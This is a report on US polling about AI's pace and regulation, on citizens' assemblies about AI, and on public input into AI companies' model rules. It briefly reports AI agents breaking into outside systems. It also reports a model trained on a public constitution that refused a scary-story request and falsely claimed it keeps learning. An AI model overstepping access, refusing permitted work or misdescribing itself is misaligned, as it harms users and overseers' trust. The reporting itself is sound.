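| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters (±3) | Is the use of AI in the US moving too quickly, too slowly or about right? | 59% too quickly | 64% | 54% |

The public was worried about the pace of AI before AI executives debated it in September. An Economist/YouGov poll in May found that 71% thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The October poll found the same share, after news of AI agents breaking into outside systems and Amodei's call for a slowdown. The comparison is rough because the October poll covered only registered voters.

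Democrats are more worried than Republicans in every poll with a party breakdown. The gap was 10 points in the Fox poll in January and between 22 and 27 points in the autumn polls. The parties may have moved apart after President Trump rejected a slowdown and Democrats began to attack him for it. If so, Democrats probably moved, since the Republican figure is 54% in both the Fox and AP-NORC polls. But Fox asked about the use of AI and AP-NORC about its development, so this is weak evidence of a trend. In September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60.

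### How the wording changes the answer

Quinnipiac and CBS asked similar questions about a week apart, and their results differ by 22 points. Sampling error alone cannot plausibly explain that gap, which is five times the combined margin of error of √(3.5² + 2.5²), or about 4.3 points.

Most of the gap comes from the most drastic answer.

| Answer | Quinnipiac | CBS News/YouGov | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
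| Stop | 30% | 12% | +18 |
| Slow down | 47% | 43% | +4 |
| Keep the current pace | 14% | 37% | −23 |
| Go faster | 5% | 7% | −2 |

Quinnipiac probably found more support for stopping AI development than CBS News did because it attached the phrase "until their safety can be evaluated" to both "stop" and "slow down". The phrase turns what would otherwise sound like a permanent ban, which far fewer people want, into a pause that lasts until evaluators have done their work. It also implies that nobody has evaluated the systems yet, and it makes keeping the current pace look like a decision to go ahead without checking. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* concludes that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. That is a fair reading of the answers to the CBS question, but nearly a third of Quinnipiac's respondents chose to stop until the systems' safety could be evaluated.

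Other differences may have contributed. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems", while CBS asked about AI research and development in general, which includes work on new medicines. Quinnipiac normally interviews people by telephone, whereas YouGov surveys them online. To isolate the effect of the phrase, a pollster would have to split one sample at random and ask each half a different version of the question.

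Support for a pause also depends on which answers a survey offers. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that about 67% of 1,509 adults favoured pausing work on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks until stronger regulations were in place. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until safety is proven. But only 30% chose to stop in the Quinnipiac poll, where slowing down was also an option. Many people who support a pause would probably accept a slowdown instead.

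Removing the middle option increases the share of people who favor caution. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox poll in which 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development of AI to rapid development aimed at staying ahead of countries like China. A month later, when Fox let people answer that the pace was about right, 59% said AI was moving too quickly. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports an even more loaded choice, because the fast option included mistakes, which few people would ask for. In that survey, 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, and 23% wanted speed even if it led to mistakes.

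These results all agree, so most Americans are probably uneasy about the pace of AI development. The polls are a much less reliable guide to whether people support a particular limit, such as a six-month pause, because support for "stopping" is more than twice as high in one reasonable version of the question as in another.

### Should governments regulate it?

Regulating AI is more popular than slowing it down, and it divides the parties less. About 80% of US adults told Gallup that the government should keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Support for keeping the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans. In the four polls on the pace of AI that reported results by party, at most 59% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast or wanted companies to slow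 down or stop. Evidently, many people who are content with the speed of AI still want rules for it.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports similar numbers from its September poll. 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, again even if the standards slowed development, and 9% opposed them. In March 2026, 74% told Quinnipiac University (2026) that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025.

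Questions that mention a downside to safety measures are better than questions that mention none, but "even if it slows development" is vague. Nobody told respondents which treatments would arrive later or what they would pay for electricity. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) went further and presented most policy options with the strongest objections to them. Its respondents preferred required safeguards to either no regulation or a ban. However, the institute is an advocacy group, and its 1,007 likely voters came from web panels that people join by choice, so the sample may differ from the electorate in ways that weighting does not correct.

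Gallup also did not ask which rules people wanted to keep, so respondents would count towards the 80% whether they had in mind privacy law or a licence for every frontier model.

### Who should decide?

Much of the case for citizens' authority depends on whether the public wants to decide, and the evidence is thin. The most direct result comes from a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports that Democratic and Republican voters agreed that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. Half of them thought AI was moving too fast. But AI came last on a list of 13 issues they said they cared about.

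The poll was commissioned for an organisation that Alex Bores, a New York politician, had just launched. The AI industry had campaigned against him in his unsuccessful run for Congress. The headline of Gioino (2026), *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*, states the organisation's aim, so it had an obvious interest in the result. That interest doesn't make the numbers wrong, and the low ranking of AI is more believable because it hardly helped Bores.

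A bigger problem is the contrast between the public and billionaires. If respondents had to choose between the two, the result mostly measures how they feel about billionaires. That choice also leaves out the most likely alternatives, such as Congress, a federal agency or independent scientists. Experts do well when they are an option. In a survey by Anthropic, 43% trusted independent experts to make decisions about AI and 15% trusted AI companies, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey*, a brief second-hand summary.

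The public distrusts those who now make decisions about AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Trust in politicians is also low. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 23% in the AP-NORC poll trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% said neither party would do a good job. In the Fox poll of December 2025, voters agreed on caution but had little agreement on who should regulate AI.

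A citizens' assembly might benefit from public distrust of companies and political parties, since its members belong to neither group. But people can distrust both without wanting to serve on an assembly themselves. People who want "the public" to decide might mean a stronger Congress, a referendum or a panel of scientists acting for everyone. Better survey questions would ask whether people would give up four weekends to serve on an assembly, and whether they would accept its decision if they disagreed with it.

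Americans are also not typical of the world. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed adults in 25 countries. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 34% in the median country. Across the countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. This gives some support to the view that neither superpower could set limits that the rest of the world would accept as fair, but it is not direct evidence of whether people would trust a global assembly more.

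### Should the public own part of the companies?

Pollsters have also asked about ownership, which is a funding decision. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) questioned 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports that 69% supported requiring AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a sovereign wealth fund (a government-owned investment fund). Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed such a fund for AI.

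Support fell to 64% when Verasight named Senator Sanders in another version of the question, according to Gizmodo. If each version went to half of the sample, chance alone could produce a difference of about 4.5 points, so his name may have had little or no effect.

People may not know what they are supporting. In February 2025, before the proposal existed, Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025) asked people to explain in a few words what a sovereign wealth fund is. Only 10% could; three-quarters did not claim to know, and most of the rest got it wrong. After reading a one-line definition, 36% favoured a federal fund, 37% opposed it and 27% were unsure.

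Support nearly doubled when the later question mentioned AI companies and a large transfer from them. Most plausibly, respondents were reacting more to the thought of AI companies keeping all the gains than to the fund itself. That is a legitimate opinion about fairness, but it does not settle who would manage the fund, whether it would vote its shares, or what would happen if investment fell. Stanciuc lists property rights and discouraged investment among the objections, and support might well be lower if respondents heard those first.

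### Strength of opinion, information and votes

A survey does badly on three of the four tests of meaningful input, because the pollster sets the agenda, respondents get little or no information, and nobody has to act on the result. It does allow for revision, since pollsters can ask the same question again.

Surveys are also poor at measuring how strongly people hold a view. In Verasight's poll, 36% strongly favoured a pause and 31% somewhat favoured it, but respondents give up nothing by ticking "strongly". Rankings are more informative because they force people to choose between concerns, so AI's last place among 13 issues matters as much as the large majorities who want it slowed. Most people can want AI to slow down and still care more about the cost of living.

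An ordinary survey cannot show whether people would keep their opinions if they were better informed. Someone who learns what a pause in AI development would delay, or how little evaluators can currently test, might become more or less cautious. Deliberative polls are designed to measure such changes.

It is easier to check whether opinions about AI change votes, because the United States held midterm elections on 3 November 2026. Four days earlier, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and suggested that this might influence the result. Democrats then won both houses of Congress by wide margins. But the news site Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot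 measures, several of them about data centres.

This fits the low ranking in the Bores poll, but opinion about AI could still decide a close race. If 60% of voters want AI to slow down and one in 30 of those would change their vote over it, that is 2% of the electorate. The same analysis found that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and AI industry groups did poorly, although groups that back likely winners will do well whatever voters think about AI.

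Candidates also talked about different problems from the ones frontier AI companies argue about. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. A voter who backed a candidate for promising cheaper electricity was not voting on when a company may release a model or whether AI may design its own successor.

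## Citizens' assemblies and panels on AI that have been held

A citizens' assembly requires people to study a question about AI before they answer it, unlike a poll or an election. Since 2023, public bodies and civic groups have held several assemblies on AI, mostly about general principles or a government's own use of it. None of those in Britain, Belgium, Taiwan or the United States could decide whether a company may release a frontier model, but they show what ordinary people recommend when they have time and information, and what officials do with those recommendations.

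### Snohomish County, 2026

In spring 2026, Snohomish County, which lies north of Seattle and has more than 870,000 residents, held a citizens' assembly on how the county government should use AI in its services. According to the *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* page of the National Civic League, which organised the assembly, the county became the largest place in the United States to hold a citizens' assembly and the first to hold one on AI.

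The county council voted 3–1 for the assembly in July 2025, according to *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026), an editorial in the local newspaper, The Herald. Most accounts credit the idea to journalists, whose reports came out a month later. In August, the public broadcasters KNKX and Cascade PBS used public records to show that city officials in Everett and Bellingham had been using ChatGPT for speeches, policy documents and replies to residents. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, the National Civic League programme that ran the assembly, says this reporting "kicked off" the process (Sanford, 2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies*). Two councilmembers, the Republican Nate Nehring and the Democrat Jared Mead, had worked together since 2021 on easing partisan division. A university centre suggested them to Civic Genius, which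 was looking for places to try the method. The reports probably made the subject more urgent, but the sponsors and the method were already in place.

#### Forty chosen, 29 at the end

Civic Genius posted 15,000 letters to random addresses and delivered about 250 more by hand to social service organisations, to reach people without a permanent address. Software then drew a random group from those who replied, chosen to match the county's population. Each member received $500 and childcare.

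Forty people were selected for the assembly, but according to *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, 32 came on the first day and 29 took part in the final recommendations. Many descriptions give the number selected as the assembly's membership. The 29 who stayed gave about 40 hours each, or 1,160 hours in total, and their pay came to $12.50 an hour, less than Washington State's minimum wage. *Assembling in the Age of AI*, an announcement by the think tank New America of an event about the assembly, credits 40 residents with more than 1,000 hours of collective work, which would be about 25 hours each.

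Eleven of the 40 people dropped out, which is a weakness. If they had less free time or less interest in AI than the others, the remaining 29 were less representative of the county than the original 40.

#### Three weekends

The assembly met on three weekends between 2 May and 7 June. The fullest account is KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). At first, members heard from academics, technology executives and a former prime minister of Norway. They also studied a list of AI tools the county already used, including Microsoft Copilot, cameras that read licence plates, and Cora, which helps emergency call operators decide what to ask. Some members were taken aback, and one asked why they were there if the county was already using AI.

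On the second weekend, members acted out scenes, such as a caller reporting a heart attack to an automated phone system that did not recognize the emergency. They then wrote proposals and pinned them to the walls for others to comment on. One group wanted the county to stop using any system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15% of the time. Others preferred 5%. Neither number suits every tool, because a mistake in a draft newsletter matters much less than one in a decision about someone's benefits. The text the assembly eventually approved ties the frequency of audits to each system's risk.

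On the last day, members edited the proposals on screens and voted anonymously by phone. Passing required 80% support, and 35 of the more than 50 proposals passed. The final report listed those with majority support below 80% as having "broad support".

Only one proposal was unanimous: that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution, after considering the scale of the problem and the tool's accuracy and accountability. Members also agreed that:

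- humans should always make the final decisions;
- an employee should check any automated outcome that harms a resident, and the resident should be able to appeal;
- the county should tell people at once when they are dealing with an AI system, and disclose when staff use AI to answer emails;
- residents should have legal recourse if their data leaks;
- the county should create a "human oversight board" of independent technical experts, community members and county employees.

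The most revealing result was the narrow failure of a proposal that the county use AI to help employees but not to replace a whole department or class of job. It got 23 of 29 votes (79%), one vote short of the 80% threshold. A high threshold means that any proposal that passes has support from nearly everyone, which makes it harder for a council to dismiss. It also lets six people keep the most contested question off the main list. Members addressed jobs, but the clear advice the council received was mainly on matters such as not wanting to talk to a robot, where residents already tended to agree.

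The oversight board deals with another limit. One member, Mhindra Lukka, told KNKX that the board should classify each system by risk and work out how to audit it. The citizens decided what they valued and left the technical judgements to a body that includes experts. This is close to the division of tasks that Xiyue recommends.

#### Scope and witnesses

Several members thought the scope was too narrow. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, said facilitators kept steering people back to the subject when they raised the environmental effects of data centres. She and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to print them as an appendix. Youngblood replied that facilitators had to protect everyone's time and focus on what the county directly controls.

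That reply is weaker than it sounds, because the county controls where companies may build. Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*, reported on 25 June, less than three weeks after the final vote, that the council had paused data centre development for at least six months. Nothing suggests that the assembly caused this, but the council made a quick and consequential decision about AI on a subject that the assembly had little time to discuss.

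No county employee addressed the assembly either. Nehring had recommended sending staff from the IT department, but the county's executive branch kept them away, saying this protected the independence of the process. That is a fair concern, but it meant members could not question the people they were writing rules for, or ask those who ran Cora how often it was wrong.

#### What the county has done since

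The council had agreed in advance to receive the recommendations, and the Herald expected it to say which ones it would and would not implement, and why. That is more than an ordinary consultation offers, but the recommendations are still advisory.

Members were due to present their report on 8 July. Five days later, Richmond (2026) reported the council's recognition in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*. This recognition did not mean that the council had adopted the proposals. Mead told Sanford that the council probably could not adopt everything, but that he would be disappointed if it just filed the proposals away. New America's advertisement for its 2 November discussion with Mead and Nehring listed what the assembly had approved but no resulting county law or policy. An organisation promoting the assembly would very likely have mentioned one.

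### Taiwan, 2024

Taiwan's deliberation on AI was larger and much shorter. Audrey Tang, then minister of digital affairs, describes it as a response to scammers who were using deepfakes in online advertisements. Tang says the government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do, then chose 447 people who were "statistically the same as the wider polity". They met online in groups of ten with an AI facilitator, and each person had to persuade the other nine before an idea went further.

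The organisers' records differ slightly, giving the subject as "information integrity", which includes false news and forged media as well as fraud. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* reports that participants compared policy options under four topics, starting with whether large platforms should regulate themselves. According to Participedia, an online database of such projects, the event took one afternoon, on 23 March 2024, and 12 of the 44 groups (27%) consisted of people who worked in the digital sector. If the results pooled all 44 groups, they did not come from a representative sample of the Taiwanese public, although the other 32 groups may have been representative.

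It was a deliberative poll, and 436 of the 447 participants stayed throughout and completed both surveys. Retention was much higher than in Snohomish County, as one would expect for an event that took an afternoon rather than three weekends.

Tang presented the results to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. In July 2024, four months after the deliberation, Taiwan's parliament passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to verify who pays for advertisements. The deliberation may well have helped by giving ministers evidence that the public would accept firmer rules, but fraud was already a major political problem, and the law could have passed anyway. The case is better evidence that a government can consult a large random group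 quickly than that the group changed the law.

### Britain and Belgium

When ministers and company leaders met in Britain for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the campaign group Connected by Data assembled a People's Panel on AI of 11 people chosen by lot. They spent the week at public events held alongside the summit and questioned experts. They then recommended, among other things, a global body for governing AI and a central role for citizens in Britain's own system for governing it.

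The panel's eleven members were too few to represent a country statistically, and nobody in government had promised to respond to them. But the panel produced its recommendations within a few days of its first session. It also had a broader brief than Snohomish County's assembly, because no council had limited it to the tools in the council's own offices.

While Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union in the first half of 2024, its foreign ministry convened 60 randomly selected residents for three weekends to say what they expected of the EU on AI. The panel came too late to influence the main limits in the EU's AI Act. Negotiators had settled the Act's substance in December 2023, and the European Parliament approved it in March 2024, while the panel was still meeting. Citizens could still comment on how Europe should apply the Act and what should come next.

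### Brussels, 2026–27

The Brussels region has a standing citizens' climate assembly, which takes up a new subject in each cycle. The fourth cycle, on responsible and sustainable digital technology, began on 10 October 2026 with about 65 residents. *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* (Hannaert, 2026) lists AI as one of several topics, along with the environmental cost of equipment, dependence on technology companies and access to online services. Access is a concern because 40% of people in Brussels aged 16 to 74 are digitally vulnerable. Members will meet again in November and December and deliver their recommendations to the regional government in February 2027.

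Hannaert writes for FARI, an AI institute run by two Brussels universities. FARI advises the assembly but does not organise it. It belongs to a committee of experts from research, government, business and civil society that suggests speakers and site visits, checks facts and comments on early proposals. This spreads the job of briefing citizens more widely than Snohomish County did, though experts can influence the proposals they comment on.

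Unlike the others, the Brussels assembly is permanent. Under its original design, members of one cycle help choose the subject of the next, and a small group of them follows up with the government on what became of their proposals. If the region keeps that design, these citizens will have some control over the agenda and a way to revisit their decision, which one-off panels lack.

### How much did the French government take up?

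The AI panels are too recent, or their effects too unclear, to show what happens to citizens' proposals over several years. The best-documented case is the French climate convention, which made 149 proposals. President Macron had promised to pass them on unfiltered.

Macron rejected three of the convention's proposals almost at once, in June 2020: a lower speed limit on motorways, a tax on company dividends and a change to the preamble of the constitution. The convention also wanted a referendum on adding environmental protection to Article 1 of the constitution. Both houses of parliament had to pass the same text before the referendum could be held, but they could not agree on one, and the government gave up in July 2021.

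Counts of how many of the rest were acted on vary widely. The government included any proposal it had taken up at least in part, so it could report that it had acted on most of them. In March 2021 the French environmental news site Reporterre counted only about 10%. In February 2021 the members gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10.

The disagreement is mostly over how to count proposals that the government weakened. The convention wanted to end domestic flights on routes where a train takes less than four hours. Parliament set the limit at two and a half hours, which spared many routes. This proposal counts as adopted under a lenient standard but not under a strict one. Counting also treats proposals as equal, so a minor labelling rule counts as much as a major tax.

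The same problem could arise in Snohomish County. Suppose its council adopted 20 of the 35 recommendations as written, weakened 10 and rejected 5. It could accurately claim to have acted on 86% of them, while a critic who counted only those adopted as written could accurately put the figure at 57%. To avoid this, a public body could agree with the members beforehand on what counts as adoption, and let someone outside it apply the rule.

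Even a strict count does not measure influence, because France might have passed some of the measures anyway, and others may have shifted public debate without becoming law. Still, the French experience is discouraging for anyone who relies on a leader's promise. The president made an unusually strong public commitment, and the members worked for months with national attention, but parliament and ministers decided proposal by proposal what to keep.

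### Attempts at world level

No panel convened by one country can speak for everyone whom frontier AI puts at risk. In *OpenGovHub discussion* (September 2024), Davies listed five ways to bring citizens from across the world into AI governance. They include regional panels that would comment on scientific reports before a summit, and a commissioning body that would pay existing assemblies to take up AI. The two more ambitious options are a global assembly with a core chosen by lot and a network of partners who would hold local discussions to a common plan and pool the findings.

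The global assembly has a precedent in one held in 2021, when 100 people chosen by lottery from around the world met online and presented a declaration on climate change at the UN's COP26 conference in Glasgow. It showed that a worldwide lottery is workable, even when members need interpreters and help with internet access. Governments had no duty to respond. The permanent Global Citizens' Assembly that began in 2024 builds on that experiment.

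A separate campaign is calling for a "citizens' track" in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum that the General Assembly created in 2025 for governments and other interested parties. Connected by Data's *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance* describes a track that would combine global deliberation with community assemblies that influence local decisions. Supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

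The UN has so far accepted much less than this. It has created the Dialogue and opened it to groups outside government, so campaigners can attend and argue for their proposals. The campaigners launched a white paper and held events in Geneva in July 2026, around the first Dialogue. At the end of that month they published recommendations for the next one, including practical steps to support a citizens' track, which suggests the UN had not yet set one up. In September they were still designing a toolkit for community assemblies.

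The plan also involves a trade-off between reach and representativeness. Local groups can organise themselves cheaply in many countries and reach people whom a global lottery of a few hundred would miss. But if they recruit whoever is interested, they lose the main benefit of sortition, and a report pooling their findings would show what many communities think but not how common each view is. A global core chosen by lot could estimate that more credibly, but it would cost more and include far fewer people.

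### The cases compared

| Process | Agenda | Information | Effect | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snohomish County, 2026 | Partly: members wrote their own proposals, on a narrow question | Partly: outside experts and a list of tools, but no county staff | Not yet known; the council may decline | Only if the council creates the oversight board |
| Taiwan, 2024 | No: organisers set four topics | Partly: short videos and one afternoon of discussion | Possibly: a related law followed | No |
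| Belgium, 2024 | Partly: broad question, chosen by the government | Largely: three weekends | Weak: the AI Act was already settled | No |
| Britain, 2023 | Largely: open brief | Partly: a few days of public events | Weak: no promise of a response | No |
| Brussels, 2026–27 | Largely, if former members choose the subject | Largely: a mixed group of experts | Not yet known | Yes, if follow-up works as designed |
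| France, 2019–20 | Partly: members chose the measures, the government the target | Yes: several months with experts | Partly: many proposals adopted in weaker form | Weak: members could grade the response but not change it |

Organisers did best on information because they could hire good speakers and pay people to attend. Only a government can promise to act or to reopen a question. All six processes belong at Level 1 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale, since the authority could block a proposal by doing nothing. Even the French process, despite the promise made there, did not reach Level 2 in practice.

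These cases also partly answer the objection that citizens are too slow. In Snohomish County, 11 months passed between the council's vote and the final recommendations, but members met on only six days, spread over five weeks. Most of the remaining time went to preparation, including raising money from five foundations and recruiting members. Deliberation took one afternoon in Taiwan and a few days in Britain. A standing body with a list of members ready to serve could avoid much of the preparation. It could not make a council respond faster, and in Snohomish County the wait for a response may prove longer than any earlier stage.

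### No comparison group

Participants often say that taking part changed their views. Hillary Moralez joined the Snohomish assembly hoping to stop the county from using AI at all, and ended up seeing its value for services such as translation. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who arrived keen on efficiency, came to give more weight to social effects. Both were probably sincere, but journalists chose whom to quote, and nobody tracked similar residents who did not take part. News about AI was moving quickly that spring, so some opinions would have changed without any assembly. Taiwan's before-and-after surveys are better evidence than anecdotes, but a change between them could come from the videos, the discussion or people's sense of what the organisers hoped to hear.

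Evaluators are often close to the process as well. The Herald said the Snohomish assembly would be independently evaluated, but the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* names FIDE North America as both design adviser and evaluator. *A New Way to Hear from the Public* quotes high praise for the members from the head of Civic Marketplace, a company that supported the article and helped write it. KNKX's reporter had taken questions from the assembly about the stories said to have inspired it. These ties don't make the accounts false, and KNKX printed plenty of criticism, but people with a stake in the method wrote much of what is known about it.

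A better test would not cost much more. An organiser who gets several hundred replies to 15,000 letters could divide suitable volunteers at random, invite one group to the assembly and survey both groups before and after. Any difference between them would come from the assembly rather than from the news or the kind of person who answers such a letter. Measuring the effect on government is harder because each county has only one council. Researchers would need to compare many similar councils, some with assemblies and some without, and the United States has so far held one assembly on AI.

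## Public input into the rules AI companies write for their models

AI companies have also consulted the public about AI's limits, mostly about how a finished model should behave when people talk to it. Anthropic sets out its rules in a document called a constitution, and OpenAI in one called the Model Spec. Both companies train their models to follow these documents, so whoever edits them can change how an AI system answers hundreds of millions of people.

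### How Collective Constitutional AI worked

The best-documented attempt to let the public write such rules is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works to give people more say over technology. It built on Anthropic's existing training method, Constitutional AI, in which a model writes two answers to the same prompt. An AI system then picks the answer that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". After many such choices, training rewards the model for giving the kind of answers the AI system picked. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* calls the method a promising starting point because people can steer a model directly by writing principles in ordinary language.

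For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 US adults, roughly matched to the population by age, gender, income and region. It could not balance the sample by race because its tools did not track it. The organisers admitted only people who had recently both discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it, because pilots without this filter had produced a lot of spam. They assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But the filter required much more than having heard of ChatGPT, so it probably excluded more than the other 42%.

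Participants used Polis, an online tool that shows people short statements and lets them agree, disagree or pass. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's own constitution. After voting on 30 statements, participants could add their own for others to vote on. They cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each, and submitted 1,127 statements. Moderators cut these to 275, removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they thought a constitution could not achieve. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because a chatbot in 2023 had no means of reporting anything. Today's AI agents can send emails, so the same proposal would now deserve serious consideration.

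The organisers did not simply keep the most popular statements. Software sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and each statement received a score:

*score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees*

If 95% of the larger group agrees with a statement but only 40% of the smaller group does, the statement scores 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38 and fails, because the cut-off was 0.723. It fails even though roughly three-quarters of all participants support it, since the larger group had about two-thirds of them. A statement with 90% support in one group and 82% in the other scores 0.74 and passes. Huang and colleagues chose this somewhat arbitrary cut-off because it left 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.

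Researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for training, which produced 75 principles. Anthropic published these in *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), and about half of the ideas overlapped with those in the company's version. The public's list put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and it more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. Some principles were about control, such as an instruction to prefer the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans".

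*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, treats the public model's good performance as a sign that AI could be shaped more democratically, but cautions that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring is stricter than a simple majority, but it protects only the two groups that the software happened to find. If 5% of participants object to a principle and are spread evenly across both groups, they lower agreement by only about five percentage points in each, so the principle can still easily pass.

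The scoring also removed the most contested questions, much as the 80% threshold did in Snohomish County. One statement put the common good above individual rights and another put individual liberty above collective welfare, but neither had enough support in both groups. Huang and colleagues also let the model decide what to do when two principles conflict, so the public had no say in some of the hardest choices.

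### Did the public's rules improve the model?

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same, including the random seed.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, by human raters | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
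| Harmlessness, by human raters | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

The ratings are on the Elo scale, which chess players use. A gap of 22 points means that people would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution only about 53% of the time. BBQ, the bias test, includes questions that can't be answered from the text provided. In one example, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a taxi on a phone, and the model is asked which of them was uncomfortable using it. A biased model guesses the grandfather. The model trained on the public's rules made fewer biased guesses, with a comparatively large improvement on disability.

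This is the best evidence that public input can improve a model, and Landemore cites it as such, but it is only one comparison between two training runs. Nobody knows how much the scores would change with another random seed or another thousand Americans. The experiment shows that the contents of the list mattered, but the model would have learned just as much from a principle on disability written by Anthropic's staff. The case for asking the public is that participants thought of something the staff had left out.

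Some of the effects were probably not what participants wanted. One principle favours the "least scary" response, and the model refused a user's request for a very scary story about death. Another favours responses that show learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the model answered that it was constantly learning and getting smarter, while the model with Anthropic's rules correctly answered that it did not learn from new experiences. Participants had seen no examples of how a principle would change a model's answers and had no chance to discuss the principles with one another. Huang and colleagues recommend including both examples and discussion in future attempts.

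The researchers also could not directly measure how well the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow specific principles. Voting on a rule gives the public little authority over AI if nobody can tell whether the model follows it.

### What Anthropic did next

According to the instructions, participants would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". The participants had a small effect. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it announced that it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights. The other 74 principles remained an experiment.

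In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with *Claude's Constitution*, a long document that explains the reasons behind the values it wants Claude to have. Anthropic argued that models need to understand why they should behave in certain ways if they are to use good judgement in new situations. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) credit several Claude models as co-authors of the document and thank colleagues and external reviewers. Willison (2026), a software developer, counted fifteen named external reviewers, two of them Catholic clergy. Anthropic held no public vote or assembly. Landemore objects that the company had already proved that public input works and lacked only the will to use it.

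The new format, a long, connected argument, makes it harder for the public to write the rules. People can vote on "The AI should be respectful" in a few seconds, but they can't assemble such an argument from separate votes. Citizens could still review a draft, demand changes or choose between rival versions, though this would take more time and preparation than Polis did.

Anthropic has since consulted more widely. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes talks with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hopes these talks might influence the constitution and the behaviour it tests for. One conversation, about how a mentor can act as an outside conscience, led researchers to give Claude a tool it could use during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Misaligned behaviour fell markedly in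 several internal tests, although the researchers don't yet know whether the reminder or simply the pause made the difference. This suggests that outsiders can contribute useful ideas about a model's character. But the talks were closer to consulting experts than to consulting the public, because Anthropic chose whom to invite rather than selecting participants by lottery.

### OpenAI's grants and its Model Spec

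OpenAI began by funding outside experiments through *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), which offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams testing democratic ways to set rules for AI systems. Each team had to involve at least 500 people. The suggested questions included how far an assistant should adapt to a user's tastes, when it may give medical or legal advice, and whom an image generator should draw when someone asks for "a CEO".

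When OpenAI announced the grants, it said that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight". But the grants covered only model behaviour, and the results were not meant to be binding, at least at first. OpenAI chose this narrow scope because it could change a model's behaviour as people recommended and test the result against the original. It acknowledged that people could also deliberate on AI's economic impact and how its benefits are distributed.

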